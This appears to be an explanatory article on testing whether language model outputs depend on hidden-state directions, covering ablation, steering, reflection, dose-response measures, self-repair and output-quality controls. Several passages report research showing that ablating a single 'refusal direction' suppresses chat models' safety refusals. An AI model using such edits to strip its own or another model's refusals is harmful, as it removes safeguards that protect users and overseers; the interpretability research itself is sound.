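# Testing whether a language model's output depends on a direction in its hidden states: ablation, dose-response curves and reversed edits

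## What is a direction in a model's hidden states, and how is it estimated?

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, transforms them many times, and converts the result into a prediction of what comes next. Researchers often find that some property of the text, such as whether it tells a story or flatters the reader, goes along with a regular shift in the intermediate numbers. They call this shift a direction. Finding one shows that the property leaves a trace inside the model, but not that the model's writing depends on that trace. To test whether it does, researchers remove, weaken or reverse the shift while the model writes and measure how the text changes. Removing the shift is called ablation, a term borrowed from biology, where it means removing a part to learn what it did.

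### Hidden states and the residual stream

The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). In each layer, attention moves information between tokens' lists, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each list separately. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, h. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

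Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the layers of a transformer do not overwrite the hidden state. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave this picture its usual form and called the running sum the residual stream. With some rescaling steps left out, the hidden state after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

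where h(0) is the starting list and a(k) and m(k) are what the attention and the MLP of layer k contribute. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. An edit made halfway up the stack therefore reaches every layer above it, which makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene. Per token it holds hundreds of numbers in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones.

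In the residual stream, there is no reason for each number in the hidden state to stand for one property. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate the model's weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. The individual units inside the MLPs can't be rotated this way, but many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. So researchers look for a fixed combination of all the numbers. A direction u is a vector of length one, and the projection h·u (the sum of the position-by-position products of the two lists) measures how much of the hidden state h lies along it. If u tracks stories, the projection should be high on stories and low on everything else.

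The assumption that concepts correspond to directions in this way is the linear representation hypothesis. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) is more critical. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending only on the size at which it was added. If a direction stood for one concept and size for its intensity, changing the size should not change the task. Hewitt optimised the vector for this purpose and allows that some directions may be truly linear, but the result is still a good reason to treat a name like "the sycophancy direction" as a hypothesis.

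### Three estimates

All the common methods start with two sets of texts, one with the property and one without. The researcher runs the model on them, records the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and looks for how the hidden states differ between the two sets.

The simplest method is the difference in means. It subtracts the average state of the texts without the property from the average state of the texts with it, and scales the result to length one:

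d = μ₊ − μ₋,  u = d / ‖d‖

Suppose a model had hidden states of only three numbers, and two stories and two instruction manuals produced these:

| Text | Hidden state | Projection on u |
|---|---|---|
| Story A | (4, 2, 5) | 6.4 |
| Story B | (6, 0, 5) | 7.6 |
| Manual A | (1, 2, 1) | 1.4 |
| Manual B | (3, 0, 1) | 2.6 |

The stories average (5, 1, 5) and the manuals (2, 1, 1), so d = (3, 0, 4). Dividing d by its length, √(9 + 16) = 5, gives u = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Story A's projection onto u is 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0 + 5 × 0.8 = 6.4. A threshold of 4.5, halfway between the two classes' average projections, classifies all four texts correctly.

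A probe is a small classifier trained on the hidden states. In its usual linear form it computes

P(story) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and the estimated direction is its weight vector, u = w / ‖w‖. Training pushes w towards whatever separates the classes best, and this need not be the line along which they differ. In the invented data, the linear classifier that leaves the widest gap between stories and manuals has weights proportional to (1.5, 1.5, 4). On that direction both stories project to 6.4 and both manuals to 1.9, a cleaner split than before. But look at the second number. Its average is the same in both classes, and the probe gives it weight anyway, because within each class it falls as the first number rises and so cancels some of the scatter.

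*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from neuroimaging to distinguish the difference in means from the probe. It calls the difference in means a pattern, the direction in which the state moves when the concept changes, and the probe a filter, the direction along which the concept is easiest to detect. If the concept varies independently of everything else in the data, a least-squares probe has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹d, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the states and d is the difference in means. The pattern and filter have the same direction when the states vary equally in all directions, but generally differ otherwise. The filter is better for detecting the concept, but there is a stronger case for using the pattern in an edit meant to change the concept and little else.

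Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of greatest variation, which is the unit vector u that maximises Var(h·u). Applied to the four states together, it gives roughly (0.67, −0.12, 0.74). This is close to the difference in means only because the class difference is the largest source of variation in this example. With real text it may not be, so researchers often pair up the texts and run PCA on the differences within pairs. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a version that first subtracts the average difference, which can remove the shift being studied. In the example, both pairs differ by (3, 0, 4), so nothing would be left to analyse after the subtraction. PCA also does not determine which end of the line means "more", so the researcher has to set the sign separately.

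The choice of estimation method sometimes makes little difference to how well a direction separates the classes. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared the difference in means with PCA on uncentred pair differences across 17 concepts and six models, and found an advantage of 0.0071 for the difference in means on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The choice can matter more for the stability of the estimate. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) estimated the same direction twice, from separate halves of the topics, and measured how well the two estimates agreed, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In one English case, the difference in means scored 0.858 and the probe weights 0.516. In Yoruba, with the same model, the scores were 0.105 and −0.016. The Yoruba estimates therefore depended almost entirely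 on which topics were sampled, and so would any edit made along them.

### What else gets into the estimate

Suppose that the third number in the invented states tracks the length of the text, and that the stories were longer than the manuals. Then u = (0.6, 0, 0.8) is mostly a length direction. A short story at (5, 1, 1) projects to 3.8 and a long manual at (2, 1, 5) to 5.2, so the cut at 4.5 misclassifies both. None of the three methods can separate the property the researcher had in mind from other differences between the classes, such as topic, register, punctuation or the website the texts came from. A researcher who ablates this direction and sees the text change may therefore have removed mostly information about length.

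The main remedy is to use matched pairs. If the stories and manuals had been equally long, the third numbers would have cancelled and d would have shrunk to (3, 0, 0). The recipe in *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) is to write 25 pairs of sentences that are identical except for the word that carries the concept. This is fairly easy for grammatical gender or the sentiment of an adjective. It is much harder for a concept like narrative structure, because swapping one word can't turn a manual into a story, and a full rewrite also changes the tense and vocabulary.

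A different error arises because, with thousands of numbers per state and only a few hundred texts, some direction will separate almost any labelling, even a random one. Held-out data, meaning texts not used in the estimate, guard against this. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured the problem by training the same kind of probe on a control task with randomly assigned labels and checking how far its accuracy on the real property exceeded its accuracy on the control task. Held-out texts drawn from the same pool do not rule out a direction that tracks length, however, because if the test stories are also longer than the test manuals, that direction will still separate them. Holding out whole topics or genres is a stricter test, and so is a comparison with surface features. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which probed for how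 a model resolves conflicting instructions, reports a peak score of 0.97. A classifier given only surface features of the prompts came within 17 points of that, so the hidden states added much less than a reader might infer from the 0.97 alone.

### Readable is not the same as used

Even a clean estimate on well-matched texts shows only that someone can read the property from the hidden state. The results in Zhao (2025), *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, would be easy to mistake for evidence that a model's output depends on the direction. Zhao scored 636 short sentences for "energy", from −5 for despair to +5 for calm and connection, and trained linear probes to predict the score. In BGE, a model that converts sentences into vectors for search and comparison, the probe had an R² (the share of the variation in scores it accounts for)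 of 0.791. Zhao then subtracted each vector's component along the probe's direction and trained a new probe, which had an R² of 0.499. Removing a direction learned from shuffled scores left R² at 0.789. In layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, removing the probe's direction lowered R² more, from 0.781 to 0.273.

A good deal of the readable information therefore lay along one direction, even though in BGE that direction carried only 3.6% of the total variance. The numbers measure the drop in a second probe's success. They don't measure any effect on output, because BGE doesn't generate text and Zhao didn't have the chat model generate any.

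In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from the final hidden states of BERT, a model that predicts words in a sentence. They then tested whether BERT's predictions became less accurate.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
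| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe identifies the start of a phrase with accuracy far above the 59% that constant guessing would achieve, yet removing this information does not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. They suspect that the model uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the negative result was shown for only one place in the network. The large drop in word prediction after removing fine-grained parts of speech also needs careful interpretation, because it involved removing 585 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing that many at random does heavy damage by itself.

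They needed so many because they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020). INLP trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats until no probe does better than guessing. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) showed that a single projection along the difference in means removes gender from word vectors about as thoroughly as 35 rounds of INLP. Belrose and colleagues explained why in *LEACE* (2023), proving that linear probes do no better than a constant guess if and only if all the classes have the same mean. Their eraser, also called LEACE, makes the means equal with the smallest possible change to the states.

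The four invented states illustrate the theorem. Removing the difference in means gives the stories and the manuals the same average, (0.8, 1, −0.6). Removing the probe's direction leaves their averages differing by (1.5, −1.5, 0), which a new probe can detect. Zhao removed a probe's direction, so part of the surviving 0.499 may come from how the direction was estimated. But the theorem's guarantee covers only linear probes, and the later layers of a transformer are not linear.

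In 2024 Arditi and colleagues applied the causal test to chat models and reported that refusal of harmful requests depends largely on a single direction. Adding the direction caused refusals, and removing it suppressed them. Several groups later found more than one direction that affects refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, confirmed in two small chat models that one direction is enough to control safety refusals. That direction was not unique, since different estimation methods produced distinct directions that worked about equally well. For refusals in general contexts, such as those that follow an instruction to decline every request, even five directions together did not give reliable control.

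## What is done to the model when a direction is removed, weakened or reversed?

To edit a direction, researchers take the hidden state at a chosen layer, change its projection onto u, and pass the result to the next layer. The part of the state at right angles to u stays the same, and so do the model's weights. The common edits differ in the new value they give the projection, and that choice affects what an experiment can show.

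Suppose a model's hidden states have three numbers and the direction is u = (0, 1, 0), so the projection onto u is the second number. A story produces the state (3, 4, 0), and an instruction manual that matches the story in every other respect produces (3, 1, 0).

| Edit | Formula | Story (3, 4, 0) | Manual (3, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half ablation, s = 0.5 | h − 0.5(h·u)u | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 0.5, 0) |
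| Full ablation, s = 1 | h − (h·u)u | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Reflection, s = 2 | h − 2(h·u)u | (3, −4, 0) | (3, −1, 0) |
| Amplification, s = −1 | h + (h·u)u | (3, 8, 0) | (3, 2, 0) |
| Addition, α = 4 | h + 4u | (3, 8, 0) | (3, 5, 0) |
| Subtraction, α = −4 | h − 4u | (3, 0, 0) | (3, −3, 0) |
| Replacement by the average, 2.5 | h − (h·u)u + 2.5u | (3, 2.5, 0) | (3, 2.5, 0) |

### Scaling the projection

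The first four rows all use directional ablation, h' = h − s(h·u)u, at different strengths s. The edit changes the projection onto u from h·u to (1 − s)(h·u). Half of the original projection remains at s = 0.5 and none at s = 1, while s = 2 reverses its sign and keeps its size. A negative s amplifies it.

Of these four, only full ablation makes the story and the manual identical along u, so it tests whether the output depends on the signal along u at all. After half ablation their projections are 2 and 0.5, and a new probe could still tell them apart by moving its threshold. The later layers have fixed weights and can't adjust to the weaker signal, so half ablation tests whether the output depends on the signal's strength.

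Reflection also keeps the information, with its sign reversed. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "concept switch", because the aim is to turn the representation of a concept into the representation of its absence. This fails in the example. The story moves from 4 to −4 and the manual from 1 to −1, so neither ends up close to where the other started. Reflection through zero swaps two classes only if they lie equally far from zero on opposite sides.

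### Adding a fixed vector

Additive steering, h' = h + αu, moves every state by the same amount. Subtracting 4u brings the story's projection from 4 to 0, the same result as full ablation, but it brings the manual's from 1 to −3. The two projections still differ by 3, so subtraction does not remove the direction, even when it is strong enough to suppress a behaviour. In *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) count it as a major limitation of additive steering that α alone does not determine how the model behaves afterwards, because the edit is the same however much of the property a state already contains.

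The two kinds of edit are related by a simple formula. For a state whose projection is not zero, adding αu is the same as ablating with strength

s = −α / (h·u)

Subtracting 4u is thus an ablation of strength 1 for the story and strength 4 for the manual. The projection varies from token to token, so a constant α corresponds to a varying s. Where the projection is already zero, ablation changes nothing at any strength, but additive steering still moves the state. A researcher who subtracts a fixed vector and reports the effect of "removing" the direction may have pushed the projection at many tokens to values that ordinary text never produces.

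### Why ablation ignores the sign of the direction

Ablating along −u is the same operation as ablating along u, because the two minus signs cancel:

(h·(−u))(−u) = (h·u)u

This holds for every hidden state and every s, including s = 2. If a researcher ablates a direction and then ablates its reverse as a comparison, the second run repeats the first computation, so finding the same drop in quality is not evidence of anything. PCA leaves the sign of a direction undetermined, which matters for steering but not for ablation, because the signs cancel.

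Comparing a forward edit with a reversed one requires an operation that depends on sign. The usual choice is additive steering with α and then with −α, which takes the story's projection to 8 and to 0. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, used a different one. For a single direction, their two edits are

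h⁺ = h − (h·u)u + k|h·u|u
h⁻ = h − (h·u)u − k|h·u|u

where k sets the strength. With k = 1, the positive edit leaves the story at (3, 4, 0) and the negative edit takes it to (3, −4, 0). A state that starts at (3, −4, 0) gets the opposite treatment. So each edit flips the projection only when it is on the wrong side of zero, whereas reflection flips it every time.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied this to eight directions at once, with k = 4, to test whether BERT uses information about where a relative clause ends. In "The skater the officers love is happy", a model that places the verb "is" inside the clause should prefer "are", to agree with "officers". The positive edit marks the verb as inside the clause and should make this error more likely, while the negative edit marks it as outside and should make the error less likely. Two opposite predictions are less likely to come true by accident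 than a single prediction that the output will get worse, because almost any large disturbance can make it worse.

### Zero or an average

A projection of 0 has no special meaning in hidden-state space. The story projects to 4 and the manual to 1, so setting both projections to 0 puts both texts below the manual's original value. If u measures how story-like a text is, full ablation makes the story less story-like than the unedited manual. Marshall and colleagues give two general reasons to expect this problem: most behaviours are typically present to some degree, and typical hidden states often lie far from the zero vector.

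Their alternative is to replace the projection with an average value q*:

h' = h − (h·u)u + q*u

This is called affine ablation, where "affine" means linear plus a constant. Like full ablation, it gives every state the same projection onto u, so the texts no longer differ along u. But that projection can be set to a value that ordinary text produces.

One option is to replace the value with the overall average, 2.5 in the example, which favours neither kind of text. Marshall and colleagues instead use the average over examples without the property, which in the example is the manual's value of 1. Whatever the text, that edit gives the later layers a value typical of text without the property. The two versions test slightly different things. The choice of replacement value could matter a good deal in one recurrent model, where Marshall and colleagues got nonsense when they used zero and coherent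 text when they used their average.

The *LEACE* eraser likewise subtracts only a deviation from the overall average. It also adjusts the state in directions other than u when the numbers in the state are correlated. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that zero replacement along the difference in means is the same edit as LEACE if the states average zero and the numbers in them are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Those are strong conditions for a language model's hidden states.

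Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide a way to measure where a replacement value lands. They take a matched pair of inputs, here with projections a and a', find the midpoint m, and give any replacement value v the dose

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

The dose λ is 1 for the unedited state, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the partner's value. Setting the story's value to zero gives a dose of (0 − 2.5)/(4 − 2.5), or about −1.67, which is more than a full swap with the manual. The same edit gives the manual a dose of about +1.67, so it exaggerates the character that the manual already had. Ahmad and colleagues worked with the activations of single units inside four chat models rather than projections of the whole state, but the arithmetic is the same. In their data too, replacing an activation with zero or with the dataset average gave doses that differed from prompt to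 prompt.

Centring the ablation formula on the midpoint m also solves the problem with reflection. The formula becomes h' = h − s(h·u − m)u, and the dose is λ = 1 − s. At s = 2 the story moves from 4 to 1 and the manual from 1 to 4, so the two swap values, which they did not do under reflection through zero.

### What happens to the length of the state

Split the hidden state into its component along u and a remainder r at right angles to it, so that h = (h·u)u + r. Ablation multiplies the first part by (1 − s) and leaves r alone. By Pythagoras,

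‖h'‖² = (1 − s)²(h·u)² + ‖r‖²

and since ‖h‖² = (h·u)² + ‖r‖², it follows that

‖h'‖² = ‖h‖² − s(2 − s)(h·u)²

The squared length of the story's state falls from 25 to 13 at s = 0.5 and to 9 at s = 1, then rises back to 25 at s = 2 (reflection). Negative strengths and strengths above 2 make the state longer than it was. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024), a steering method, relies on reflection preserving length. An edit moves the state by |s| times the size of the projection, so reflection moves the story's state by 8, even though it leaves the length unchanged, and full ablation moves it by only 4.

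Length matters because most transformers rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each attention or MLP block. In a simplified version that divides the state by its length, the original story becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the fully ablated one becomes (1, 0, 0). The next block receives a first number that is two-thirds larger, even though the edit didn't change that number directly. The effect is small when u carries a small share of the state. If the projection accounts for 4% of the squared length, full ablation shortens the state by about 2%. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports a related change after removing single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Setting one last-layer head's output to zero shortened the residual stream by around 5%, and zero generally changed the length more than other replacement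 values did.

Additive steering changes the hidden state's squared length to ‖h‖² + 2α(h·u) + α². The squared length for the story is 73 with α = 4 and 9 with α = −4. Forward and reversed edits of equal size therefore produce states of different lengths unless the original projection h·u was zero.

That difference can affect the text separately from the property under test. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained probes on seven models and found that a state's length alone gave almost no information about the concepts they studied, such as sentiment and toxicity. Length did affect fluency, which they measured by perplexity, a score that is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. When they let the length grow modestly in strongly steered models, while keeping the angle between the state and the direction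 fixed, perplexity fell by a factor of up to 1.8 and the intended effect of the steering changed little.

### Which layer and which tokens

In early layers the model may not have computed the property yet, and after a late layer there are few layers left to use it. Many researchers therefore edit the layers in between. Marshall and colleagues chose a layer close to the middle after inspecting the output, and found that a poor choice had no effect or produced nonsense. Aparin and Gaintseva edited all seven of their models three-quarters of the way through the layers. A probe's accuracy is an unreliable guide to which layer to edit. Ravfogel and colleagues could read clause boundaries from every layer of BERT, but only edits to this information in the middle layers changed the verb as English grammar predicts. If a researcher picks the layer with the largest effect, the final measurement needs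 texts that weren't used to choose the layer, because the largest of many noisy effects tends to be an overestimate.

The choice of which tokens to edit matters because attention moves information between them. If the edit changes only the last token of a prompt, attention in a higher layer can bring the property back from the unedited states of earlier tokens. Marshall and colleagues edited every token at their chosen layer, as did Aparin and Gaintseva, so everything the lower layers computed had to pass through the edit.

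### How later layers write the component back

Even editing every token guarantees the new projection only at the edited layer. As Fel and colleagues point out, later layers read the edited stream but add their outputs to the full stream, so they can write along u again. If full ablation leaves the story's state at (3, 0, 0) and the next layer adds (0.5, 2, 1), the state becomes (3.5, 2, 1) and its projection onto u is 2. That layer may have computed the property from other parts of the state that correlate with it, or from traces that no linear edit removes.

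Elazar and colleagues found that BERT can recover removed information in later layers. They removed coarse part-of-speech information from one layer and trained new probes on the layers above it. The later probes lost only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points of accuracy when the removal was in one of the first seven layers, but 16.6 to 46.4 points when it was in a higher layer. The pattern reversed when the word itself was hidden from BERT, and removal at the second layer then left the later probes at most 42.1% accurate. A plausible reason is that a visible word gives strong clues to its part of speech, so BERT can recover it.

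Models can also compensate for a removal without restoring the direction. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) ablated one attention layer and found that a later one then had a much larger effect on the output than in the intact model. More recent experiments suggest that this self-repair increases gradually rather than switching on when something is missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) weakened a group of attention heads in GPT-2 small in four equal steps. The output of known backup heads grew by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%, while that of matched random heads grew by less than 1%.

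Ahmad and colleagues argue that there is often no backup. Of 81 units that could respond to the edited signal, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the dose. Before any ablation, 52 of those 68 were already passing the signal to the output with its sign reversed. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which looks like compensation. On either account, the drop in output after an ablation is a net effect and can understate how much the intact model relied on what was removed. However, the self-repair experiments removed heads, layers and single units, so the size of the effect may differ for a direction in the residual stream.

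### One site or all layers

Later layers can write a direction back after it is removed, so the standard remedy is to repeat the ablation at every layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) estimated a direction for derailed responses at layer 40 of a model and removed it at all 80 layers for this reason. Most of the derailing disappeared, but 9 of 50 responses in one half of the test items and 5 of 50 in the other still derailed.

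Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, compared a narrow edit with a wide one. They estimated a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B-IT, a small chat model, from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they told the model to answer or to refuse. They then edited this direction in three ways, using the same 100 prompts each time.

| Edit | Where | Change in refusal, in percentage points | 95% interval |
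|---|---|---|---|
| Projection set to the average for answered prompts | Layer 15, last token of the prompt | −6 | −11 to −2 |
| Projection set to zero | Layer 15, last token of the prompt | −5 | −10 to −1 |
| Full ablation | Every layer and token | −45 | −55 to −35 |

At the single site, replacement values of zero and an average gave almost the same result, but extending the edit to more layers and tokens made a ninefold difference. Someone who had run only the single-site test might have concluded that the direction plays a minor part in refusal. Che and Li added the layers and tokens together, so the comparison does not show which were responsible. Either would fit their interpretation that an edit to one token tests one location in a computation that may span many.

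How much of the computation an ablation has to cover also depends on the architecture. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied Ouro, a model that runs its 48 layers four times in succession. Each pass tends to reconstruct the original content, so an ablation had to cover all the remaining passes. In Huginn, which repeats a block of four layers, an ablation acted only within a window of about two repetitions, and editing the last window worked exactly as well as editing all of them.

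A wide ablation is also harder to interpret because a direction that tracks refusal at layer 15 may track something else at layer 3, where removing it is an additional disturbance. *LEACE* describes a procedure called concept scrubbing, which fits a separate eraser for each layer instead of reusing one direction. It works upwards because every edit changes the states that the layers above receive. With either method, an edit at every layer and token disturbs the model far more often than an edit at one site, so a fair control has to remove another direction at all the same places.

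## How is the quality of the output measured, and what should the ablation be compared with?

A model's output depends on a direction if removing that direction worsens the output in the way claimed, and by more than comparable edits along other directions do. To test this, researchers need a measure of output quality and a set of control edits. No single measure detects every way that text can get worse. The most common control, ablating a random direction, is weaker than it looks because it usually removes far less from the hidden state than ablating the target direction does.

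### Two uses of perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. The model reads from left to right and at each position assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Over N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256. The fourth root of the product is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that root, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If an ablation lowers the first probability to 1/4 and the third to 1/16, the perplexity rises to about 5.7.

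Researchers use perplexity in two ways. In the first, the edited model reads ordinary text, often a set of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-2, and a rise in perplexity means that the edit has damaged prediction in general. But the model never has to continue its own writing in this test, so a small error can't compound as it can over several hundred generated tokens. The result also depends on the choice of text. Encyclopedia articles contain few stories, so an ablation could ruin a model's stories and barely change its perplexity on WikiText-2.

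In the second, researchers compute the unedited model's perplexity on the edited model's text. High perplexity means the text is surprising, which is true of both nonsense and original writing. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee quality either. If the edited model writes a sentence with a perplexity of 20 and then repeats it nine times, and the unedited model gives each repeated token a probability of 0.95, the perplexity of the whole passage is about 1.4, far lower than any good story would get. A researcher who checks only for a rise in perplexity will miss this kind of collapse, the breakdown of the output into repetition or nonsense.

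### Repetition and task accuracy

Loops are easy to detect. One can count the share of short word sequences that have already occurred in the output, or run the text through a file compressor, which shrinks repetitive text much more than varied text. Longer texts also compress better, so the outputs being compared need to be of similar length. However, a random list of words would pass both checks because it hardly repeats or compresses.

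Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, pushed seven models from one output language to another and recorded repetition and entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens. Strong pushes in the late layers of Qwen 3.5-2B, a small chat model, made it repeat itself whether the push was towards Chinese or English. Entropy collapsed only when the push was towards English, so a check based on entropy alone would have missed the repetition when the push was towards Chinese.

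Accuracy on tasks with known answers is more objective, and it can reveal failures that look like success on the main measure. Srivastav gave the same model 200 easy science questions in English while steering it towards Chinese.

| Condition | Correct answers | Answers in a valid format | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 92.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Instruction to use Chinese | 85.5% | 99.0% | 70.5% |
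| Moderate push | 80.5% | 87.0% | 98.0% |
| Strong push | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The strong push left the model unable to give a single usable answer, even though it was the best of the four on output language alone. With the moderate push, 92.5% of the 174 validly formatted answers were correct, about the same accuracy as without an edit. Most of the loss therefore seems to be in formatting rather than knowledge, although the questions that still got a valid answer may have been the easier ones.

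An edit that preserves accuracy on one set of tasks can still reduce it on another. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose steering settings for four models so that accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks would fall by no more than a set limit. At the settings chosen under a limit of 3 percentage points, accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in choosing the settings. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by 6.63%. Raj used only 64 mathematics problems per condition, and only 14 of the 56 individual declines were statistically clear. Still, an edit that does a little damage at every step would be expected to reduce accuracy more on mathematics problems, which require many good tokens in a row, than on multiple-choice questions, which require one.

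### Judges and readers

None of these measures captures much of a story's quality, so many researchers ask another language model to rate the text. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) introduces *SteerScope*, an evaluation suite that uses such a judge for fluency and reports both the edited model's score and its change from the unedited model's score on the same prompts. The change matters because a score of 3 out of 4 may be a large drop for one model and normal for another.

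Revealing the expected result to a judge can bias its ratings, as can the order of the two texts. Srivastav hid the hypothesis and the edit from the judge, showed it 800 pairs of responses in random order, and repeated 83 of them with the order reversed. Srivastav also computed BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, between the edited and unedited responses. These scores had a correlation of 0.666 with the judge's ratings. Some pairs scored as similar even though an important fact had changed. A similarity score would also count an improvement as a deviation.

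A blinded judge can still be inaccurate. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared an automatic judge with three human raters and got a macro-F1 of 0.562, where 1 is perfect agreement across the rating categories. They considered this too low to base conclusions on. Raj used a blinded judge but did not check it against human raters. Judges can also misread collapsed text.

How the worst outputs are handled before judging also matters. Raj generated 288 sets of three responses, one with a negative push, one with none and one with a positive push. Twelve sets contained a response that was unfinished after 4,096 tokens, and Raj removed those sets. This is reasonable for measuring how sycophantic finished answers are, but in a test of quality it would discard the most damaged text and make the edit look less damaging than it was.

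Blind comparison by human readers is the most direct measure for something like a story. Each reader sees an edited and an unedited text, unlabelled and in random order, and picks the better one. This is slow, and small samples are often inconclusive. With 100 independent pairs, the 95% interval around an even split is about 10 percentage points either way, so a 58–42 preference could be chance. Readers may also favour longer texts. A preference for the unedited text doesn't show that the edit removed the property in question. Readers would have to answer a separate question about that property, and also compare the unedited texts with the output of a control edit.

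### Lost creativity or general decline?

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, looked for parts of two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, that support creative writing. They ablated one attention head or one quarter of an MLP at a time, replacing its output with its average, and measured how far two creativity scores fell. One score, called surprise, is the average distance in meaning between consecutive sentences of a very short story. GPT-4 gave the other score. They then took the ten components in each model with the largest combined drop and tested whether ablating them also made the model more accurate on trivia questions.

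A fall in creativity scores could mean that the model had become worse at writing, so Glazer and colleagues used perplexity in both of the ways described above. They measured each model's perplexity on stories written by the ablated version of the other, and found no substantial rise compared with stories from the intact version. On WikiText-2, ablation raised perplexity from 6.501 to 6.512 in Qwen (0.2%) and from 6.395 to 6.414 in Llama (0.3%).

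These checks make a broad loss of language ability unlikely, but they are less good at ruling out dull repetition. A story that restates its previous sentence scores low on both surprise and perplexity, and the statistical test on the stories checked only for an increase in perplexity. A count of repeated phrases would have detected this kind of repetition.

Some of the ablated models got more trivia questions right, which is better evidence against general decline because damage rarely improves accuracy. Glazer and colleagues compared these gains with those from ablating 200 randomly chosen components. The gains for several, but not all, of the ten creativity components were well beyond the random range. They also checked that the answers hadn't just become shorter. They ablated components rather than directions, and an attention head's output can vary along many directions at once, but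 the same design can be used to test a direction. If removing a direction lowers one score while general measures stay flat and a different ability improves, general decline isn't enough to explain the results.

### Why a random direction is a weak control for ablation

The simplest control edit uses a random direction. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to draw every coordinate from a normal distribution and scale the result to length one. In that study, increasing the strength of interventions along such directions did not systematically change how often the model declined to answer, though this was tested in only one generation run.

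For ablation, the trouble is that a random direction contains almost nothing to remove. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in d dimensions sum to 1, so each averages 1/d. No axis is special to a random vector r, so its squared cosine with any fixed state h also averages 1/d. The typical projection is therefore

|h·r| ≈ ‖h‖ / √d

For a state of length 100 in 4,096 dimensions, the projection onto a random direction typically has a size of about 100/64, or 1.6. The projection onto a target direction at a cosine of 0.2 to the state is 20.

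| | Target direction | Typical random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Projection removed | 20 | 1.6 |
| Share of squared length removed | 4% | 0.024% |
| Length of the state afterwards | 98.0 | 99.99 |

Ablating the target direction moves the state 13 times as far as ablating the random one and removes 164 times as much squared length. If the text gets worse only under the target ablation, the cause may be the direction or just the size of the removal. But if the random ablation did as much harm despite being so much smaller, there would be little reason to think the output depends on the target in particular.

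The formula closely matches measurements from two models. In the abstention study, the cosine between random directions and the target was about 0 ± 0.02 in Qwen3-4B, whose hidden states have 2,560 numbers. The formula gives 1/√2,560, or 0.0198. Luo and colleagues measured a spread of 0.0141 in Qwen3-14B, where the formula gives 0.0140.

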